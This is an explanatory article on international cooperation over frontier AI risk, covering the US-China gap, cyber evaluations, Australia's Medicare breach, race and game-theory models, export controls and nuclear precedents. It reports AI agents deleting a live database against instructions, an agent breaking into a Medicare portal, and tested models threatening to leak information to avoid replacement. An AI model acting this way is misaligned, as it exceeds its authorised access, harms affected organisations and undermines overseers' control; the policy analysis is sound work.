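# International cooperation on AI risk: what states can do together that none can do alone

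## Who builds frontier AI and what protects the public now

International cooperation on AI risk is governments working together to keep advanced artificial intelligence from harming people. It ranges from shared scientific assessments to proposals for treaties with inspectors. Most of it concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write text and code and answer scientific questions. When a developer connects it to software tools, it can also act as an "agent" that carries out a long task with little human help.

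The frontier moves every few months, and definitions of it differ. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines it by what a system can do and sets no size threshold. The European Union's AI Act relies on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

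Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train (a figure it grades as speculative) and that Kimi K2 Thinking, a strong Chinese model of the same year, took about 4.2 × 10^24. On these estimates, the EU threshold would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2 Thinking, unless the European Commission used its power to designate a model below the threshold.

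### How close the United States and China are

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

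Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best US models. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months over three years, with a range of four to 14 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

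Other analysts see near parity between Chinese and US models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in autumn 2026 that Bloomberg Intelligence had found Chinese models 3% behind on LiveBench, a public benchmark, down from 15% earlier that year. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index.

The two sets of numbers are compatible, because a small difference in score can represent months of work. In Epoch's data for December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, about 5% below the 152.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out ten days later. But OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, had scored 146.8, so on this measure DeepSeek had not quite reached a level that OpenAI passed more than seven months before, though the margins of error overlap. Time is the more useful unit for public safety, because a government needs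 to know how long after a dangerous ability first appears in one country it will reach another.

Even the estimates in months may understate the American lead. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. It also cites work by IFP, an American think tank, which finds that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should yield a lead of about 13 months. The estimated lead is only about half that, and IFP attributes the difference mostly to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. There is little evidence for how much distillation contributes, but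 if IFP is roughly right, part of China's speed comes from following the United States closely, and a slowdown in American releases would slow Chinese laboratories too.

Individual rankings deserve less weight than the evidence above because they can change within months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that talk of China "catching up" has continued even though evaluations have put Chinese models behind throughout the past year.

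### Three risks that cross borders

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack. In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

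The exercise had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it shows a threat to small, badly protected organisations but little about well-guarded ones. Still, Kimi K3's model safeguards, which are built in to block dangerous uses, did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot was also about to publish the model for anyone to download. A criminal in one country could then use the Chinese model to attack a hospital in a third. A month earlier, the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

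Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users in ways they cannot easily stop, and it can cause harm without anyone intending it. In a small case from July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database after the user had asked it to pause code changes. Larger cases followed in 2026, when agents being tested at American companies reached real systems outside their test environments.

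How far this could go is much less certain. The World Internet Conference bases its view of catastrophic loss of control mainly on laboratory evaluations and expert judgement. In one of these evaluations, models from several companies threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced, but the people and the company in the experiment were fictional.

The third risk is escalation between states, in which an AI incident or a fear about AI pushes governments towards conflict. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in one country breaks into the controls of another country's power grid during a military standoff. The victim may need days to work out whether a general ordered the attack, a criminal paid for it, or the agent did it without being told to, and its leaders may retaliate before they find out.

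The example is hypothetical, and the evidence for this risk is mostly analogy. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Human error, technical faults and misunderstandings nearly led to nuclear catastrophe several times, despite decades of careful management. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents" because he thought they were inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. An AI accident might also unfold too fast for people to step in.

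### The layers of protection

Protection against these risks comes in three layers: the developer's own measures, national law, and agreements between states. If one layer fails, the next can catch the failure.

The developer can examine a model before anyone else uses it. Companies test for dangerous abilities, pay people to attack their systems (red teaming), and publish safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when a model reaches set levels of capability. They also train models to refuse some requests and run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. These measures are useful, but each company writes its own standard and largely judges for itself whether it has met it.

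These safeguards also depend on the company keeping control of the model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, the numbers that make up a trained system. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or take it back. According to Epoch AI, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore protect the public for only a few months before similar general ability is available without it. The gap may be longer for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never achieved full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

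National law is the second layer. In early December 2026 its main parts are these:

- In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information, order corrective measures and fine providers.
- In the United States, California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
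- The White House Accord of September 2026, between the federal government and leading technology companies, is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty for doing so.
- China regulates by subject. It has issued measures on generative AI services (2023), the labelling of AI-made content (2025) and human-like chat services (2026). Official guidance on agents dates from May 2026, and the third version of a national safety framework from September.

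The World Internet Conference scored how well prepared 24 countries were on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had reasonably stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how AI systems are deployed. The scores are the judgement of a writing group drawn mainly from Chinese institutions, and they measure what a country has set up, which may differ from how it performs in an emergency. The pattern is still believable, because a ministry can issue a rule much faster than it can hire people able to test a frontier model.

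The third layer, agreement between states, takes several legal forms. A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that join it, but not for non-parties. A political statement records what governments intend and creates no legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023, is an example. In a technical arrangement, specialist agencies agree on how to test, measure or exchange information, often without a treaty.

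Legal force is a poor guide to practical effect. A treaty may only create an organisation, as when 29 countries agreed in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The British and American institutes had no treaty between them on the matter, yet they publicly reported Kimi K3's weak safeguards seven days after its release.

Any agreement that restricts its members raises the question of verification, or how each party can check that the others are complying. Verification is hard for AI because the technology is dual use, meaning that it has both peaceful uses and harmful or military ones. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or a thief exploit it. The chips that train a model for drug research can also train one for cyberwarfare. An inspector who confirms that a data centre exists therefore learns little about whether its owner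 is keeping to the agreement.

### From shared evidence to inspected limits

Some forms of cooperation require states to give up much more than others. Sharing evidence requires the least. Governments support a common scientific assessment, as they do for climate change through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but remain free to ignore it. The United Nations now has a similar panel for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* warned in July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

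Common tests require testers in different countries to agree on the same methods, or a score from London will mean little in Washington or Beijing. To examine a model before its release, testers also need access from the developer, but companies may fear exposing trade secrets and governments may fear exposing military ones.

To issue an incident warning, a government has to admit to trouble at home while it is still going on. Some states would do this through an incident channel, an agreed line for warning another government of a serious AI accident or attack. The United States announced one with China in September 2026. CeSIA suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency's Incident and Emergency Centre as a template, but says an AI version would have to work much faster. Only seven of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had stable arrangements for cross-border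 notification, shared case records and joint exercises.

Common rules go further because they commit states to impose the same requirements on their own companies. One design in CeSIA's survey would certify whole jurisdictions, and a country whose regulation met the agreed standard would gain access to the other participants' markets. That would give companies and governments a commercial reason to join, provided those markets were large enough that being excluded would matter.

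Under the most demanding agreements, states would accept limits on what anyone may build and let others check compliance. The checks could include visits by foreign or international inspectors to facilities the agreement covers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once suggested that the very largest computing clusters should submit to "the equivalent of international weapons inspectors". Such limits require verification. A state can use a shared scientific report without trusting the other readers, but if it holds back its own developers while a rival secretly continues, it gives up its lead for nothing. One proposal, the MAGIC plan, would go further and move advanced AI development into a single international facility. CeSIA calls it politically challenging but notes that governments considered similarly radical schemes for nuclear weapons when those weapons were new.

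## Why one country's rules are not enough

CeSIA gives three reasons why a country cannot protect itself from AI risk by regulating at home. No country has a monopoly on AI development, the harm crosses borders, and a government that regulates alone may fear falling behind. These reasons apply much more strongly to some countries and protections than to others. States also have several alternative strategies that need no agreement with an adversary.

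### What a state can reach

A state can license, audit or stop an AI project only if it has some power over the people, machines or money behind it. The country where a developer trains its models has power over all three, but a country that only suffers the effects may have none.

Australia was in the second position in 2026. OpenAI had set an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without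 an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at the responsible agency did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it arrived. Some of the delay was therefore Australia's own, but the government had no chance to act for the first 83 days.

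The company had no clear legal duty to tell the authorities sooner. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The United States had no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour either. An Australian rule limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered the agent, because it was running an unreleased model.

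The direct harm was small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it minor. A delay this long could matter far more if the flaw were worse. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes a minister's estimate that AI has cut the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

In November the Australian government announced a new regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not quickly report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harm by its own AI model. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

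A state can influence companies beyond its territory if they want something from it, which is a fair challenge to the argument that its rules stop at its borders. Australia has some of this leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic both want to be the main buyers of computing power from data centres planned there. The European Union has more. A company that sells there may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to build two versions of a product, which scholars call the "Brussels effect".

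But the leverage depends on the developer wanting to do business in the country. It does little against a laboratory with no Australian customers, and nothing against an anonymous criminal who has downloaded a model's weights. Compliance is also hard to check from a distance. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to frontier laboratories. It suggests that laboratories training models offshore could meet this requirement through the international network of AI institutes, so even this national law would rely on institutions abroad.

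The United States is in a much stronger position. In the Medicare case, a federal law could have required OpenAI to tell the victim within days, so American rules would have been enough without a treaty. National rules are also a precondition for cooperation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that Washington and Beijing would each have to require companies at home to report serious incidents before the two governments could warn each other. But neither country's law can set the precautions in the other's laboratories.

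### The least careful project

In an invented example, five projects across several countries are developing advanced AI, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. One country hosts two of the projects and can regulate only those. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is one minus the chance that all five projects avoid one, which is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

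| What the projects do | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| All five keep a 2% risk | 9.6% |
| The two in one country halve their risk | 7.8% |
| The two in one country eliminate their risk | 5.9% |
| All five halve their risk | 4.9% |

Perfect safety in one country protects that country's citizens less than a modest improvement in every country would. It still cuts the danger they face by nearly a fifth, from 9.6% to 7.8%.

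When the projects are equally risky, the total risk is roughly the sum of the individual risks. The weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, appears when one project is much riskier than the rest. If the fifth project has a 10% risk and the other four stay at 2%, the total is 17%. If the four careful projects eliminated their own risk, everyone would still face 10%. Bringing the careless project down to 2% instead would reduce the total slightly more, to 9.6%.

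The most important assumption is independence, which means that a disaster at one project gives no information about the chance of one at another. Real projects copy one another's methods, use the same software and train on each other's outputs, so the same hidden flaw could appear in all of them. In the extreme case where all five fail together or not at all, the yearly risk is only 2%, but halving the risk at two projects would not lower it, because the other three would still face the original danger. Assuming independence therefore overstates the total risk here, and may also make unilateral action look more effective than it is.

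The example also holds the other countries' behaviour fixed. A country that develops better safety methods could publish them, which might lower everyone's risk. Or its caution could slow it down, and a rival might see a chance to overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The number of projects could also change, and a first disaster might frighten the others into stopping. Nobody knows whether 2% is close to the right figure, so the example is useful for comparing policies but not for estimating the danger.

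### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how one developer's choices affect another's. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

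A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* sets how much skill matters. When *μ* is low, the teams have similar capabilities, and cutting corners on safety can decide the race.

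The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing on its own. In the simplest case, the *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes that win more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The equilibrium is where gain and loss are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

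When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its own safety to *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

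In a third, middle case, each team knows only its own capability. The table below applies the paper's formulas to all three cases, with *μ* set at 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

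*Chance that the race ends in disaster*

Lower enmity helps in every row with any risk to reduce. Having fewer teams usually helps too, but in some settings extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own strength. This is because only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, information tends to increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to take risks. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that governments will build trust by showing each other what their AI can do. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach, but their model can't be used to compare the two effects, because its teams can't negotiate. The researchers do suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge projects or agree to depart from the equilibrium.

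The model also has no regulator, and it assumes that safety always slows development. Some safety is good for business, because few customers want an agent that might delete their data. In the model only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in the five-project example any project can cause one. The Medicare breach happened during an evaluation, well before any developer had won the race. The model also assumes an enormous prize for finishing first. If several developers can share the benefits, as they do in today's chatbot market, the pressure is weaker. These simplifications mostly make the race look worse than it may be. However, the paper also leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe a state that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory, and this omission makes the race look safer.

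### Two kinds of standoff

Whether an agreement could stop such a race depends on what each side wants when the other is careful. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. The name comes from a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them may leave to chase a hare.

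A race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how dangerous its participants think it is. In an example with invented payoffs, two states can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better by rushing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other is careful and 1 instead of 0 if the other rushes.

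If leaders come to believe that rushing alone carries a 30% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everybody, the value of rushing alone falls to 0.7 × 4, or 2.8. That is less than the 3 from mutual care, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best to be careful if the other is. A state would still rush if it distrusted the other enough. On these numbers, it needs to be at least 83% confident of the other's caution for being careful to be the better choice. If leaders put the chance of disaster at 50% and the other payoffs stay the same, 50% confidence is enough.

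In a stag hunt, good evidence about the danger and about the other side's behaviour may be enough for states to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect information is not enough unless cheating also has consequences, such as losing access to markets or the other side's restraint in later years. AI probably presents both situations. Neither Washington nor Beijing benefits if an AI agent accidentally gets into a nuclear command system, but either might accept considerable risk for a military advantage.

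### Who has to take part

Some protections work without every country taking part. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods (benefits that no country can be shut out of) by whose effort produces them. The examples below apply his categories to AI.

| Type | Barrett's kind of example | Possible AI example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a better safety test and publishing it | One capable state |
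| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Keeping the weights of a very dangerous model from leaking | Every state that has such a model |
| Aggregate effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Lowering the total accident rate across all projects | As many as possible, big developers above all |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Every state able to do it |
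| Coordination | Common technical standards | A shared format for incident reports | Enough states to make it the norm |

A country acting alone can supply much of the first type, which depends on a single best effort. If the United States finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, it can share the method without a treaty. But it would still depend on foreign laboratories to use the method, so adoption can become a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful laboratory.

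Even when a problem requires every relevant country to cooperate, that group may be small. Smallpox was a weakest-link problem for the whole world because the virus could survive in any country, and the last natural outbreak was in Somalia. But only a few countries can build frontier AI, so an agreement on it could start with the United States and China and still cover most of the danger. This advantage may not last, because each time open-weight models match an ability of closed ones, that ability can be misused almost anywhere instead of in a few places.

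### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

If cooperation is so difficult, the leading state could try to stay far enough ahead that it has time to be careful. One advantage is that it doesn't have to trust anybody or open its data centres to inspectors. It will also meet each new danger first, and can use the months before its rivals catch up to test its models, repair critical software and build defences. The race model supports this strategy, because a longer lead permits a higher safety level.

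The American lead may be too short for the safety work needed. It is probably less than a year, and nobody knows whether making a much more capable system safe would take four months or four years. Pausing to solve one problem would also leave less time for the next. After a six-month pause, a seven-month lead would be down to one month. The pause would use up less of the lead if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation from American models.

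No single decision-maker controls a country's lead in AI. An American company that pauses alone may lose its place to another American company within weeks, so the US government would have to impose the pause on all of them. Even then, countries that are behind would later reach the same capability with whatever precautions they chose. Meanwhile, they have a reason to hurry. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argued at an event covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A lead is probably worth having for safety, but its value depends on a government using it to slow down, and governments that don't are usually afraid of losing it.

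### Denying rivals chips

Export controls aim to lengthen the lead. Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms, which can be copied quickly, because chips are physical objects made by a very concentrated industry. The United States has restricted China's access to them since October 2022, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, which control other essential parts of the supply chain. If compute limits a rival's progress, controls can slow that rival without its consent. They can also keep terrorist groups and careless companies from doing large-scale training.

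CeSIA sets out several objections to export controls on chips. More efficient training lets developers do more with each chip, so the controls weaken over time. It's hard to know in advance which states would behave responsibly, and countries refused chips may become less willing to cooperate elsewhere. Controls can also encourage a rival to build its own industry. After the United States restricted exports of satellite technology in the 1990s, the US market share fell from 73% to 25% in a decade while China's capability grew. The comparison is suggestive at most, because market shares fall for many reasons and advanced chips are much harder to copy than most products.

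Enforcement is imperfect too. Traders in Shenzhen were still selling restricted Nvidia hardware in November 2026, while Washington was tightening its controls, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026).

Export controls still have some effect despite smuggling, because smuggled chips cost more and are harder to build a large data centre with. The bigger weakness is that denying chips to China doesn't make American laboratories more careful. The controls also began mainly for military and economic reasons, so Beijing has little reason to see them as a safety measure. They might do more for safety as a bargaining tool. One proposal in CeSIA's survey would let companies buy advanced chips if they passed audits and inspections and joined a "white list", which would give a rival a reason to accept checks.

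### A coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for a middle course between acting alone and bringing in every country at once. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) gives a critical account of the essay. At home, Amodei wants independent testers to examine models above a compute threshold, and governments to have the power to block or withdraw those that pose unacceptable risks. He also proposes that democracies coordinate their regulation, share chips and chipmaking technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access. Under his plan, the remaining countries would join later.

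Starting with a coalition of allies has strong advantages. Allies already exchange intelligence, and they could agree on common tests much faster than a global conference could. Together they host the leading American developers and control crucial parts of the chip supply. If membership brought access to chips and markets, outsiders would have a reason to accept the rules. The Medicare breach shows that such a coalition would also need to improve cooperation among its own members. The United States and Australia are close allies in the Five Eyes, yet word of the breach took 83 days to reach Canberra. A shared reporting deadline between the two countries could have prevented that delay, and it would not have required China's agreement.

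Ryan replies that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system out of control, would threaten people regardless of which governments had joined the coalition. Inspectors need to see what is happening where the risk is, including in states the coalition would exclude. He adds that states are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. He also says that Amodei mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak cyber defences and overstretched hospitals. Unlike the coalition, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspection system included rivals as well as friends.

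Ryan also acknowledges a precedent that is difficult for his own side. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons, ending a decade of negotiations. He concludes that work on verification should start early. A sceptic could equally conclude that states will never accept the necessary checks, in which case a coalition is the best available option.

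The objection about visibility seems stronger than the one about legitimacy. China's willingness to hold back a military technology will depend more on what the United States does than on who drafted the text. But no coalition can verify what happens in a laboratory it can't enter, and withholding chips from China gives it less reason to let inspectors in. A coalition is therefore a good way to manage the allies' own developers, but only a partial solution for everything else.

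### Deterrence by sabotage

A more drastic answer does not depend on agreement between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate them, first with cyberattacks on the training run and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. Knowing this, they argue, no state would make an all-out attempt. The paper calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

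One clear advantage of sabotage over a treaty is that the threat doesn't depend on anyone's promise. Frontier training needs huge buildings that use a lot of electricity, and these are hard to hide and easy to damage. A threat to stop a computation might also be more believable than a nuclear threat, because stopping a computation is much easier than surviving a nuclear war.

But a deterrent works only if both sides know what will trigger it. A missile launch is obvious, but an AI project becomes threatening gradually, and people may recognise the decisive step only afterwards. A government could start a war over a harmless model by acting too early, or wait until it is too late to stop a dangerous one. States could respond to the threat of attack by moving their computers underground or spreading training over many sites, which would make rivals more nervous and spying less reliable. The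 threat is also irrelevant to crimes committed with smaller models and to accidents like the Medicare breach, which no state would bomb a data centre over.

The paper acknowledges that such a standoff could go wrong, and recommends that states clarify how they would escalate and keep large data centres away from cities. These measures work better if both governments discuss them. Deterrence may well be part of why a state would accept limits on AI, but keeping it stable requires some of the communication it was supposed to make unnecessary.

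### The danger of a world authority

Some people oppose strong international control because a body that could inspect every large data centre and forbid any training run would have extraordinary power. Under the MAGIC plan, it would also have the only frontier AI. People can often resist a bad government by emigrating or finding foreign allies, but no country would be outside a world authority's control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that much stronger global governance could prevent some technological catastrophes but could also make a lasting tyranny more likely.

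The worry also has less extreme versions. The most powerful members might control the body in practice and use it to preserve their lead. Large companies could help write licensing rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. An honest authority could be wrong about which research is dangerous, and no laboratory elsewhere would be free to show its mistake.

One reply to the worry that an international body would concentrate power is that the alternatives would too. If a single state or company wins a race to build overwhelmingly capable AI, most of the world will have no vote in what it does. An international body at least has several members who can object. Another reply is that states can divide the body's powers. Inspectors who count chips don't need to own a model or see its weights, and states could keep the right to withdraw or appeal. Ryan wants a body connected to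 the United Nations to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, with regional organisations and independent assessors working alongside it.

Each veto or right of withdrawal that guards against tyranny also gives a cheating state a way out. The risk of tyranny is a serious objection to a single global laboratory, and a reason for caution about any body that can refuse permission to train a model. It has little force against milder kinds of cooperation, because an office that passes on accident warnings cannot stop anyone from training a model, and each government is free to ignore the results of a common test.

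## Nuclear non-proliferation and international inspection

In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority over atomic energy that would have owned every dangerous nuclear plant. The talks were deadlocked by the end of that year, and the inspection system that states built later is much weaker. That system has still lasted for more than half a century, and people who want international control of AI often cite it as their model.

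### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US secretary of state asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a way to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the committee's panel of advisers. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, credits the physicist Robert Oppenheimer with most of the resulting proposal.

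*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) rejected relying on inspection alone to control atomic energy. If countries ran their own uranium enrichment plants, each would have a reason to stay close to being able to build a bomb in case its rivals were doing the same, and inspectors would have to guess what every plant was for. The report proposed transferring the dangerous work from national governments to an Atomic Development Authority, which would control uranium supplies and run the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

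Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to a new United Nations commission on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept international ownership, which he expected to make checking simple because any national enrichment plant would itself be a violation. He also demanded that punishment for violators be certain, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

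The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto a penalty. Baruch wanted no veto for atomic violations because a long Council debate would use up the time other states had to respond. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also wanted to spread the plants around the world so that no one country could capture most of them.

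The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Under Baruch's plan, states would first agree on a charter. The Authority would then survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over all its knowledge only when the controls were working. Until then it would keep its monopoly, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners.

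Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. A telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes Gromyko's call for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. States would have three months to destroy them, and would work out controls separately. Like the American plan, this asked the other side to take the first risk, because only the United States had any stocks and it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

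On 1 July, while the commission was still meeting, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approach could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other required, and he criticized American terms that protected the US nuclear monopoly. The veto clause also hurt the plan's chances. Time reported within days of the speech that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, puts more weight on Stalin's determination to have one. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show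 that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin also seems unlikely to have let an international body manage Soviet uranium plants, and the problem of who goes first would have remained.

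### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, left nuclear plants and weapons under national control. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material isn't being used for weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. All members also commit to negotiating towards nuclear disarmament.

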